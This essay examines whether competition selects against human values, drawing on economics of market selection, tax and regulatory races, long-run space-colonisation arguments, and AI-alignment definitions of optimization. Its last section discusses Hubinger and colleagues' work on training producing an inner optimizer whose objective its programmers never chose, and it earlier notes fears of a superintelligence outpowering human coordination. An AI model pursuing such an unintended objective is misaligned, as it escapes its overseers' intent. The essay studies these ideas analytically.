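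Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined Friedman's argument at length. Looking back in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) reports that whether simple models of an evolving industry supported Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman had never mentioned. Two likely ones are that firms with the resources to expand do so, and that some firm already behaves like a maximizer, since selection can't favour a behaviour that no firm has. Winter still saw some value in selection arguments, and *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter 1971) proved a theorem of this kind for a competitive industry, with the assumptions written out. Winter's complaint was that most economists relied on the conclusion without stating the assumptions, using it as what *Competition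 and Selection* (Winter 1987) called a "crutch" for theories built on other grounds.

With Richard Nelson, Winter developed an alternative in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, a firm has certain capabilities and decision rules and sometimes searches for better ones, and the most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest. Winter drew on field studies by researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who had found that large companies set prices and output mainly by standard operating procedures. These routines give firms the persistent behavior that Friedman's coin-tossing firms lacked, because a company that followed a procedure last year will probably follow it this year.

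In one of Nelson and Winter's models, firms end up behaving as if they maximized profits. Blume and Easley explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that the model holds prices fixed and gives every firm access to the same technology, so one way of doing business is always the most profitable. Nelson and Winter warned that the ranking might change with market conditions. For example, a haulage firm whose large lorries use a lot of fuel may be the most profitable in its trade while fuel is cheap, but the first to fail when fuel is expensive.

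### What markets select for

Selection itself also changes prices. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) model firms that can invest only what they have kept from earlier earnings and whose output affects prices. Under fairly mild conditions, only profit-maximizing firms survive, which is Friedman's result, but the economy as a whole may still not settle down. As one kind of firm expands, the price of its product falls, other firms become more profitable, and capital moves toward them. If prices are sensitive enough, this cycle can continue forever, and in one of their examples the economy produces less than it could with the same resources, even though selection favors profit-maximizing firms.

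Survival in this model also depends on the owners' patience. Blume and Easley show that it depends on an owner's return multiplied by a discount factor, which is the value the owner places today on a dollar next year. Suppose one owner earns 5 percent and values next year's dollar at 96 cents, while another earns 4 percent and values it at 98. The products are 1.008 and 1.019, so if those returns lasted, the second owner would eventually drive out the first despite offering sick pay, because the second owner consumes less along the way.

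Risk further weakens the link between profit and survival. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Dutta and Radner proved that an entrepreneur who raises money from investors and pays them dividends out of uncertain earnings is certain to fail if he maximizes the expected value of discounted dividends. The policy that maximizes this value is to pay out everything above a fixed level of reserves, which a run of losses will eventually exhaust. Entrepreneurs who keep more in the business earn less for their investors but have some chance of surviving forever. After long enough, nearly all the surviving firms may be ones that did not maximize profits.

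Economists have asked whether markets favour investors with accurate beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks the coin is fair. They start with equal wealth and bet against each other on every toss, each dividing all their wealth between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. Each head multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5. After a typical hundred tosses, with sixty heads, Ann has about seven and a half times as much money as Bob, whose share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 12 percent. Bob may still win many of the bets and not suspect that anything is wrong.

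This is a small case of a result Blume and Easley published in 1992. If one trader's rule for saving and investing gives the highest expected growth in share of wealth, that trader eventually owns everything. The rule need not be the one a rational person would choose. A trader with perfectly accurate beliefs who prefers a cautious portfolio or a pleasant life can lose out to one whose rule is irrational on any account but makes wealth grow faster.

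The argument that competition favors accurate beliefs is strongest when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible future event. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000, and Blume and Easley proved more generally in 2006, that if traders in such markets are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs, those with persistently wrong beliefs lose all their wealth in the long run. Traders sell their claims on futures they consider impossible and buy more claims on the futures they expect, so a trader who is wrong has sold his share of the future that actually happens. This result holds whatever the traders' attitudes to risk.

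Real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets selection can fail to favor better-informed traders. Blume and Easley describe optimists who overrate an asset and bid up its price. Better-informed traders see that it is a poor buy, so they save less and spend more now. That decision is right for them, but it drives them out of the market while the optimists save and accumulate wealth. The optimists can also keep unprofitable firms going by continuing to invest in them.

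In these models, markets select for growth in wealth. Good sense, efficiency and meanness spread only when they increase that growth, and each can also slow it.

### How strong selection is among real firms

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, more than they would if selection worked quickly. The economist Chad Syverson (2011) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Less productive plants are more likely to close, so selection does occur, but many of them stay in business.

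These gaps last for years, but they shrink. In the estimates Syverson cites, roughly 60 to 80 percent of a plant's lead or lag remains a year later. Even at 80 percent, only about a tenth would be left after ten years. If the growth gap between the two groups of firms shrank at that rate, the generous group's share would stop falling at about 49 percent. Sick pay may well cost the same every year, so the comparison doesn't refute the 500-year calculation, but anyone who relies on such a calculation should explain why the disadvantage would last.

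Other work suggests that selection can be slow and can sometimes favour weaker competitors. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a journal's special issue, describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competing organisations take a very long time to reach a stable pattern, and weaker strategies often survive if they establish themselves early. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, luck carries over from year to year and is occasionally extreme, so the best results come mostly from luck and selection can work against the most skilled firms. The introduction also covers Barnett's finding that large organisations tend to survive even when they are weak competitors, because their size protects them.

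Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, asked which advantage keeps a plant open. Most studies measure output in dollars, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive even if it wastes materials. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson chose eleven products that vary little between makers, including ready-mixed concrete, coffee and block ice, for which they could measure physical output and prices separately. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less. Efficiency and demand both helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more, so a wasteful concrete plant can outlast an efficient one if local builders prefer to buy from it.

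Selection on profitability therefore protects a value that customers will pay for, whether or not that value makes the firm more efficient. It also favours practices that increase profit without increasing output. A fish farm that disconnects its filter produces no more fish, but it earns $299 more a month, which gives it an advantage over its neighbours.

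## What limits the loss of values under competition

Firms that offer sick pay, cities that tax heavily and people who write poetry all still exist, so something slows or stops the losses that the selection claim predicts. Alexander lists four restraints: excess resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He calls the first three "bad reasons" why things haven't got worse. He considers coordination the one good reason, though he doubts that people will manage enough of it.

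### Excess resources and slack

Alexander compares the present to a whale carcass that has sunk to the sea floor. The first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, but they breed and others arrive, and soon they are all hungry again. On his view, people can spend time on art and philosophy because resources have grown faster than the population. That could end once minds run as software, since such a mind could copy itself until it had used up all the spare hardware.

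Nintil replies that population is moving the other way, with women in rich countries having fewer than two children on average. But an average can hide a small group that is growing fast. Alexander's example is Quiverfull, a movement of Christians who have as many children as they can. Its supporters calculate that if they start as 2 percent of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will be half the population within three generations. This is correct if every child stays in the movement. But the supporters themselves say that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults, though they expect to keep more of their own. At that rate, an average of only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, too few to replace their parents, and the movement would shrink. Copied software might not lose members in this way.

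Excess resources are one source of slack, which is a competitor's freedom to spend on things that don't help it compete. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander argues that slack can also lead to improvements that intense competition would prevent. He imagines eyeless animals that need three rare mutations, in order, to see. Each mutation adds a part of the eye that requires 1 percent more food and is useless without the other two. If food limits the animals' numbers, those with two parts leave about 2 percent fewer descendants, so they halve relative to their eyeless rivals about every 35 generations and will probably die out before the third mutation occurs. Where food is plentiful, needing 2 percent more of it doesn't reduce their number of descendants, so they can survive long enough for the third mutation to occur.

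The example of the eye counts against the idea that the leanest competitor always wins in the end. It is less reassuring about art, which may never bring a competitive advantage that makes up for the resources it uses. Some competition is also still necessary for the fully developed eye to spread.

### Physical limits

Slaves who are starved and kept awake do less work, so competition between plantations stops short of the greatest possible cruelty. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveholders often paid wages or sold slaves their freedom because it was profitable, and that slavery in the American South was probably inefficient. Nintil objects that the economic historian Robert Fogel found Southern slavery efficient, and that most specialists now side with Fogel. If they are right, an extremely brutal system could prosper within the limit set by slaves' physical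 needs, so that limit was a poor protection even before any new technology.

Alexander expects technology to lower the limit further. Meal substitutes and stimulants reduce the need for food and sleep, GPS makes escape harder, and a robot needs no rest. In 2012, Sotala had made a similar list of things people cannot yet do, such as handing all their thinking over to unconscious programs, and warned that each inability protects something they value. But some limits will remain. No technology known to physicists would let a competitor travel faster than light, which matters in the long-run dispute below.

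### Customers, voters and imperfect competition

Firms also compete by giving people what they want. Alexander calls this one of civilization's greatest advances, but a fragile one. If coffee growers find a pesticide that raises yields but sickens drinkers who don't know about it, they will use it. If the plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird that neither the workers nor the customers care about, the bird will be lost. Politicians keep prison terms too long because one released convict who kills someone could end their careers. Better propaganda would widen the gap between winning votes and serving voters, and automation could leave many people without work or money to spend.

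Zvi answers in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that "poisons don't keep making their way into the coffee". He thinks pessimists assume something close to perfect competition, a textbook market where many sellers offer identical goods, anyone can enter, and everyone has complete information. Price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a firm that spends more than production requires loses money. Real markets rarely work like this. For example, a café with loyal customers can pay its staff a little more and survive.

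He makes the same point about Alexander's examples. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, foragers never completely died out, and the United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on defence. The last example is weaker than it looks, because those allies could save money partly by free riding on American protection. But the list does refute the claim that competition has already destroyed everything of value.

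Alexander didn't think that, and he offered his four restraints to explain the same facts. He and Zvi differ mainly over how much the restraints matter now. Zvi concedes that his reassurance would fail against artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimization process. He also suggests, though he admits he hasn't yet justified it, that people usually give up slack to be seen giving it up. For example, an office worker who stays until ten for show may add nothing to the firm's profits, in which case competition between firms is a poor explanation of her hours.

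Nintil adds that laboratories can test coffee, customers can sue, and buyers who cared about pickers could pay extra for "Fair Employment" coffee produced without robots. These measures work for harms that somebody can detect and has the money or legal standing to oppose, but they do little for the bird.

### Coordination

Alexander thinks coordination needs agreements and some way to enforce them. Governments have both, as do guilds, religions and groups of students who shun cheats. Because the people who run these institutions also compete for jobs and votes, he considers absolute monarchy as a way to escape competition. A monarch supposedly never has to compete again, but Alexander worries that the country would then depend on one man's whims. The premise is also doubtful, since even Stalin needed generals and officials who might have replaced him.

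Technology helps people find allies, but it also makes trade harder to trace and police. Alexander's larger worry is that a superintelligent machine would have more power than everyone who might coordinate against it.

Nintil believes people need less enforcement than this because they aren't entirely selfish, and suggests assuming they are 95 percent selfish rather than the 100 percent Alexander seems to assume. That change would not be enough to keep the polluted lake clean. Suppose a farmer values a dollar of his neighbours' money at five cents of his own. Disconnecting his filter gains him $299 and costs them $999, which he counts as about $50, so he still disconnects it. He would keep it connected only if he valued their dollar at about 30 cents or more. If filters cost $40 a month instead of $300, disconnecting would gain him only $39, which is less than $50, so farmers like him would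 keep the lake clean.

Mild altruism can therefore solve dilemmas where the temptation is small compared with the harm. It is a better answer to the trap claim than to the selection claim, because considerate farmers still earn less than inconsiderate ones unless their neighbours reward consideration or punish the lack of it.

### Races between jurisdictions

A country that coordinates internally still faces competition from others. Alexander imagines a community that walls itself off to protect its values, and predicts that foreign armies, ideas and businesses will force it to compete or spend ever more on the wall. American states and national governments have competed for business for decades, which gives some evidence of how much they concede to attract it.

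An American company can choose which state's company law governs it, wherever it does business. Many choose Delaware, which earns a large part of its revenue from them. In *Federalism and Corporate Law*, the law professor William Cary (1974) called this a race for the bottom. He argued that because managers choose the state, Delaware writes laws that suit them at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter (1977), also a law professor, replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* that if Delaware law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Raising money would then be more expensive for those companies, and they would be easier to take over, so managers had reason to choose laws that investors liked.

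The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Robert Daines, 2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Guhan Subramanian, 2004) found this advantage only among small firms, and only until 1996. Larger firms, which made up 98 percent of the sample by size, showed no effect in any year from 1991 to 2002. This result is hard to reconcile with a steep race in either direction. The findings also don't show how employees or neighbours fared, since a share price needn't reflect their interests.

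Corporate tax rates look more like a race. The average rate in rich countries fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to below 35 percent by 2001. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, estimated that when other countries cut their rates by one percentage point, a country cuts its own by about 0.7. Because each response is smaller than the cut that prompted it, the cuts shrink and eventually stop. If every government had its own reasons to cut by one point, their reactions to each other would bring the total cut to about 3.3 points. Revenue from the tax didn't collapse, partly because governments removed deductions as they lowered rates. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a 15 percent minimum for large multinationals, though in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions.

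Governments are tempted to relax their pollution rules. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on Industrial Activity* (2002) compared American counties under strict and looser air-quality rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others, though some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties. Yet David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) found that states which adjusted their enforcement to match competitors sometimes tightened it as well as loosened it.

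Competition can even raise standards. David Vogel (1995), in *Trading Up*, called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers must meet California's rules to sell in its large market, and once they have paid to do so, they benefit if their rivals must meet the same rules elsewhere. German manufacturers that already built cleaner cars for Americans supported tighter limits in Europe. The effect is strongest for standards that an inspector can check in the product itself, such as pesticide limits on coffee, and weaker for those that leave no trace in it, such as the coffee pickers' wages.

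### Whether values survive in the long run

Over centuries, all four restraints might fail. Bostrom thought a singleton, or single world power, might then be needed to control evolution. It would do this by changing the fitness function, which is what a creature needs in order to multiply. A tax that made callous behaviour unprofitable would be a small example of such a change.

Hanson is more certain than Bostrom that people's present values will lose out. In *On Evolved Values*, he expects descendants to value mainly reproduction, because their other values will lose ground to it. The only way he sees to prevent this is a government strong enough to stop evolution across the whole civilization. That would work only until the civilization met expanding aliens, and he thinks it might slowly rot before then.

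In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman answered the argument that competition leads to the loss of values by imagining two civilizations colonising space. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, and the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can send out equally fast probes and wait to build anything pleasant until they have claimed the most distant galaxies. Until then, their probes only need storage space for some extra instructions. He estimated that this might slow a probe by a trillionth, which would leave the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

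This still slows growth, as sick pay slowed one group of firms from 5 percent a year to 4, and over unlimited time and distance even a slowdown of a trillionth would be decisive. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach, so the competition ends long before so small a difference matters. At the firms' growth rates, a group growing a trillionth more slowly would take about 15 trillion years to fall to half the size of the other. Shulman's argument also requires the instructions to survive the journey unchanged. He expects error-correcting codes to ensure this, so the exact copying that Alexander fears in software minds would here preserve their values.

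Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in 2013 that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources now, whatever they eventually want them for. Selection should therefore favour patience, but among patient actors it should not favour any goal over another. He thinks selection hasn't worked this way in the past because animals don't plan that far ahead and people can't reliably pass on their values. Children form their own values, and a foundation's values slowly shift toward those of the staff it hires. Machines that plan well and choose their successors' values would face neither obstacle.

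Patience alone doesn't make someone's aims good, since a tyrant can be patient. Christiano expects people's long-term preferences to resemble their stated moral views, which is a separate and less certain claim. His broader idea, that good actors can copy whatever works for their rivals, later became known as the strategy-stealing assumption.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, examines where that assumption might fail. He thinks Alexander's essay treats two problems as one. In the first, competitors waste resources that all of them would rather keep, and an enforceable deal would help everyone. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would accept such a deal, because burning galaxies for speed leaves less metal for paperclips. In the second, a competitor with Locust values likes burning galaxies. If destroying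 a galaxy lets it reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster, nobody can offer it anything better, and coordination in the ordinary sense fails.

Agents with good values may have other handicaps. They might refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, and they might need to protect fragile humans. Each of these can put them at a disadvantage every year, which Shulman's plan of competing first and enjoying the results later doesn't account for. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require preventing some kinds of competitor from arising or growing strong. He finds this frightening, because a power able to do that could also be tyrannical, or stop people from learning and experimenting.

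The loss without such control would depend partly on what Locusts would be like. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and Carlsmith thinks consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge points out that harsh competition produced human values. Competition can therefore produce kindness, but it did so among animals that raise helpless young and live in groups, and a self-copying program may not need to do either.

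The optimists' argument also depends on property being secure. A civilization that stops expanding to enjoy its galaxies can keep them only if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Otherwise it must keep arming while it has neighbours, and its pleasures again continually take resources it needs to compete. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving Locusts unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, but thought serious precautions necessary if war in space doesn't favour the defender. Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident it does, and their confidence surprises him.

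## Competition tested against definitions of optimization

Alexander assumed that a competition, taken as a whole, optimizes for something. AI researchers use several definitions of optimization, and even a case as simple as the polluted lake meets some of the main ones but not others. Whether a competition optimizes is a separate question from the dispute over Locusts, which is about which competitors would end up with the galaxies.

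To apply these definitions, we have to specify how the lake changes from month to month. Suppose the thousand owners take turns, ten a month, to reconsider their filters, and each does whatever earns more that month. Disconnecting a filter always gains its owner $299, so nobody who reconsiders keeps one running. After 100 months every owner has had a turn, and all the farms are dumping waste, no matter which ones ran filters at the start.

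### Flint's optimizing system

In 2020, Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program corrects the new number and arrives at the same answer. Bouncing billiard balls are not an optimizing system because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit.

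The fish farms meet the definition. If each of the 1,000 filters is either running or not, the lake has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible configurations. The basin of attraction contains all of them, and the target set contains only the one with no filters running. If a charity installs 200 filters overnight, the number of unfiltered farms drops to 800, but the owners disconnect the new filters when their turns come, and the lake returns to having none running.

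Flint also asks how far one can separate the part of a system that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. This is easy for a robot that moves a vase. A tree will grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down, but no part of the tree directs the growth. The lake resembles the tree in this respect, because Steve decides about his own filter and nobody decides about the total. If Steve's successor filters on principle, the total settles at 999. Flint thinks insisting on finding the responsible part is a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He would stop asking whether something is "an optimizer" and ask only whether the whole system is an optimizing one.

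The problem is that Flint's definition of an optimizing system is very broad. Roughly speaking, it covers any equilibrium that people return to after a disturbance, whether they like it or hate it. British drivers keep left, and tourists who drift to the right soon move back to avoid oncoming traffic, although nobody is competing. Alexander's country of electric shocks qualifies if the citizens punish the occasional rebel and carry on as before. So would a village whose members fine anyone who neglects the irrigation canals and then repair the canals. Applying the definition to the lake adds little, because the farmers' incentives already implied that the dirty water would persist.

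### How a fine moves the target

A fine of less than $299 a month for running without a filter leaves the target at 1,000 unfiltered farms, and a larger fine moves it to zero. Under the larger fine, the number returns to zero even after vandals wreck 200 filters, provided the owners can replace them. At exactly $299, no owner gains by adding or removing a filter, so the lake, like the satellite, stays in whatever configuration someone last pushed it into.

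The farmers are equally greedy in all three cases, and they share the same lake. With a $300 fine, their greed leads them to the arrangement with the highest joint profit. Other targets are possible. If half the farms had filters that cost $500 a month to run, a $300 fine would leave those 500 farms dumping waste and the rest filtering. Any "goal" one reads into the lake's behaviour therefore depends on the rules as much as on the competition, and the claim that competition optimizes for dirty water applies only under one particular set of rules.

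Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can retarget a robot, but no comparable change works on a ball in a valley. A tree is in between, since growing leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once. The lake is harder to classify because persuading one farmer changes only one decision, while changing one number in the rules changes a thousand, provided somebody inspects the farms and collects the money.

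Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated this in an old thread, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* One thought that retargetability separates natural selection from water running downhill. A change in the environment sends a population in a new direction by the same mechanism, but it is hard to imagine giving water a different "downhill". By that standard, competition plausibly counts as an optimization process, but the same flexibility makes it odd to treat any one result as its purpose. Another commenter objected that a variable can rise steadily without anything optimizing it. If a country's output grows every year, for example, "the country is optimizing its output" is only one possible explanation.

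### Kosoy's review and the size of the target

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed Flint's definition and found little new in it. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to fixed rules, already had the concept of an attractor. An attractor is a set of states that a system tends toward from many starting points and stays near after a small disturbance. Kosoy considers Flint's condition about disturbances redundant because a system reaches the target from anywhere in the basin, so a disturbance that leaves it inside the basin cannot stop it from getting there.

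Kosoy's larger objection is that the definition is too broad. Bacteria spreading through a population would count as optimizing for infection, and runaway global warming as optimizing for a higher temperature. These dangers and AI need very different remedies, so grouping them all under "optimization risk" doesn't help much. In her view, an agent also has to learn, so that it can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The lake's return to 1,000 unfiltered farms requires no such ability, since each farmer only has to look at his bills and subtract.

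Flint had conceded much of this. His essay describes the link to attractors, and when a reader asked whether a black hole makes its galaxy an optimizing system, he answered that it does, and that he did not yet have a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization*, from Dovetail, a group that researches the theory of agents, says that no formal definition is generally accepted. It also counts systems with attractors as optimizers, though boring ones compared with agents. That seems a reasonable choice of vocabulary, but anyone who adopts it can't then argue that competition is dangerous because it is an optimizing system, since a marble in a bowl is one too.

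Flint's definition also leaves open how small the target set must be. He requires it to be small relative to the basin, but treats optimization as a matter of degree. The universe as a whole drifts toward disorder, but he excludes it under this requirement because nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered. A system that avoids just one of its thousand possible states has a target set slightly smaller than its basin, but few people would call that optimization.

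The proportion also depends on what the description includes. Suppose every fish farm has a lamp that switches off at dawn. If the description covers lamps as well as filters, the lake has 2²⁰⁰⁰ configurations and still ends each night in one of them. The target is now a proportion 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller, although the farmers and their competition haven't changed. The lamps are irrelevant, but the definition doesn't determine which features are relevant, so an observer has to choose them.

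Another difficulty is that some competitions push in one direction without a fixed end point. Two countries in an arms race may keep adding missiles for as long as they can pay for them. Flint recognised the problem when a reader brought up someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so has no set of target states. Ranking states would handle such cases, but Flint was wary of this because one can invent a ranking that makes almost any system look like an optimizer.

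### Yudkowsky's bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had built a measure on such a ranking in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a way of weighing them, which might simply be counting. One finds the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. The optimization power, in bits, is then:

log₂(1 / share)

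An outcome in the top thousandth scores about 10 bits, and one in the top millionth about 20.

The lake's score depends almost entirely on how the person measuring it ranks and counts outcomes. If more dumping ranks higher and each on/off pattern of filters counts as a separate outcome, the score is 1,000 bits, because only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns has every farm dumping. If only the number of unfiltered farms matters, there are 1,001 possible outcomes, and the same lake scores just under 10 bits. If outcomes are ranked by the farms' joint profit, every outcome is at least as good as this one, so the score is zero.

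Yudkowsky meant the figure to express how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimizing, so it also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, includes this explicitly as a default distribution, which can represent what one expects if nobody acts. The lake has several possible defaults. Every farm dumped its waste before anybody invented the filter, so a lake without filters could be what happens when nobody acts. The default could also be a lake of conscientious farmers, each with a 99 percent chance of keeping the filter on.

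| Default, and what ranks higher | All 1,000 farms unfiltered | 600 farms unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Every pattern equally likely; more dumping | 1,000 bits | 33 bits |
| Every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely; more dumping | 10 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Each farm filters with 99% probability; more dumping | 6,644 bits | 3,026 bits |
| No farm ever installs a filter; more dumping | 0 bits | 0 bits |
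| Every pattern equally likely; higher joint profit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Even with the default and ranking fixed, the number of bits doesn't track how hard the farmers are competing. Suppose every filter is running at the start and the bits are calculated using the first row. After fifty months, 500 farms are dumping. About half of all possible patterns have at least that many farms dumping, so the lake has gained about one bit. The next fifty months add the other 999. Yet in every one of the hundred months, ten farmers disconnected their filters to gain $299 each.

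Under the formula, someone can choose the ranking after seeing the result, so any pattern of filters can be put at the top of some ranking and score 1,000 bits. Yudkowsky saw this problem. A coin tossed thirty times gives some string of heads and tails, and for all anyone knows a mind wanted exactly that string. He answered that assuming an optimizer is justified only if it improves predictions by more than the complexity it adds, and if no simpler description does as well. For example, if a coin always comes up heads, saying that the coin *wants* to adds nothing.

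The lake meets part of this standard. A visitor who has no idea which farmer will disconnect next can still predict how the process ends, and Yudkowsky thinks talk of optimization is most useful in cases like this. But the visitor could predict the same ending more simply by assuming that each farmer takes whichever option pays more. That assumption also leads to the correct prediction that a $300 fine will clean the lake, while assuming that the lake is optimizing for dirty water leads to the wrong one. So by Yudkowsky's criterion, the 1,000 bits are no reason to describe the lake as an optimizer for dirty water.

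The ranking is a problem for natural systems in general. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) considers attempts to work out what a system computes by first assuming an objective function that it optimizes. No such function is available for the vast majority of natural systems, and even an organism's basic goal can be hard to identify. Competition among firms has much the same problem. People designed many of its rules, but for different reasons and often against each other's wishes.

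Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states, so an arms race qualifies even though it has no end point. It reserves "optimization power" for the rate of optimization, by analogy with energy and power in physics. On the first row's assumptions, the lake averages 10 bits a month as it goes from fully filtered to 1,000 unfiltered farms. The definition is useful because anyone who says that competition optimizes must name the ordering. For example, the lake's trajectory goes up if states are ordered by the amount of dumping, but down if they are ordered by joint profit.

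### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's measure gives such different results partly because people use "optimization" for two kinds of process. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, separated them in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can produce any of the available options, find out how good each is and try again, and only its final choice matters. Many computer algorithms work this way. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path through the world, and everything it does changes what it can do next. *Control vs Selection*, a post that applies the distinction to civilisation, illustrates selection with a device that teleports its owner to any point in space and back until the owner finds the target.

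A selection process has an explicit list of options and scores, so one can compare its output with a random pick. With a controller, somebody has to decide what else might have happened, and perhaps what the controller was aiming at. Demski thinks there may be no correct objective to measure a controller by. The lake has the same difficulty. It goes through one sequence of configurations and can't sample a thousand patterns and go back to the best, and the farmers lose real money along the way. If the lake is an optimizer at all, it belongs with the controllers, and one would expect the disagreement over whether it shows 1,000 bits of optimization or none.

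Among controllers, Demski ranks bottle caps below thermostats, which sense a temperature and correct it. Plants are like very complicated thermostats, with many sensors and no single place that stores a target. The lake is somewhat like a thermostat too, since the farmers undo any change in the number of filters. But unlike a thermostat, which responds to the temperature, the farmers don't respond to the number of unfiltered farms, because that number doesn't change what a farmer gains by disconnecting a filter.

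The street of bakers is closer to selection. Different ways of running a bakery really exist, customers test them, and the worse bakeries close. Demski counts natural selection as a selection process for similar reasons, but admits that it fits one of his criteria badly, because its trials take place in the world, where each one matters, and not on a computer that can discard the failures. Markets fit even less well. In a selection process, the quality of an option doesn't depend on what came before. In Blume and Easley's models, however, selection itself changes which firms are most profitable, and a search algorithm whose scores changed every time it found a good option might never settle.

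Demski says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that it may separate two ways of analysing a process more than two kinds of process. A more recent post, *Optimisation*, distinguishes selective from predictive optimization, which is easier to apply. When something reliably achieves an outcome, predictions about how to achieve it may be guiding its behaviour, or selection may have shaped that behaviour. A hacker breaks into a secure system by using predictions, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection.

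People who mistake selection for prediction tend to assume that somebody intended the result and that the behaviour will carry over to new circumstances. The post's example is political extremists who believe the system exists to keep them from owning a house. They may be right that things are suspiciously well arranged against them, but they overestimate how much of it anybody designed, and may conclude that some group could simply decide to change it. Conversely, somebody who sees no designer may underestimate how much trial and error has gone into an old custom, and scrap it too quickly.

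The fish farms don't quite fit either category. Each of the thousand farmers correctly predicts what a filter will do to his own income, and the dirty water is a by-product of those predictions. Nobody predicts or aims at a lake without filters, and no farm has to close for the lake to end up that way.

### Search over a represented objective

The strictest definition concerns what happens inside a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The paper examines when training might produce a neural network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective its programmers never chose. For that purpose, a system's behaviour is not enough to classify it as an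 optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, so the cap is *optimized* without being an optimizer.

The lake fails this test because no part of it compares and scores patterns of filters, or even different totals. It does contain a thousand optimizers, since each owner compares two options, filter on and filter off, against an objective that he could write down, his monthly income. A regulator who worked out which fine would produce the cleanest water would also be an optimizer. None of the owners has "no filters on the lake" as an objective, and all of them would earn more if the lake never reached that state.

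An objective can still be inferred from the lake's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this a behavioral objective, and warn that anything has one, even a bottle cap, whose objective may be only to behave like a bottle cap. An optimizer's behavioral objective is likely to be more informative, because the optimizer computes its actions from the objective it represents and so should keep pursuing it in new conditions. "As many unfiltered farms as possible" describes the lake perfectly until the inspector arrives with a $300 fine, after which it describes the opposite of what the farms do.

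This definition may be too strict. People might not meet it, since nobody has found a single objective function stored in the brain. Demski objects that it excludes powerful controllers such as plants, which could do a lot of damage without searching for anything. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described his own group's definition as very mechanistic. Hubinger and colleagues also depart from the definition in their paper. To illustrate how an optimizer can produce another with different goals, they treat evolution as an optimizer that selects for genetic fitness and that produced human brains, which have other goals. But evolution doesn't represent fitness as an objective anywhere. They say in a footnote that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny, and the same caution applies to anyone who uses it for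 markets.

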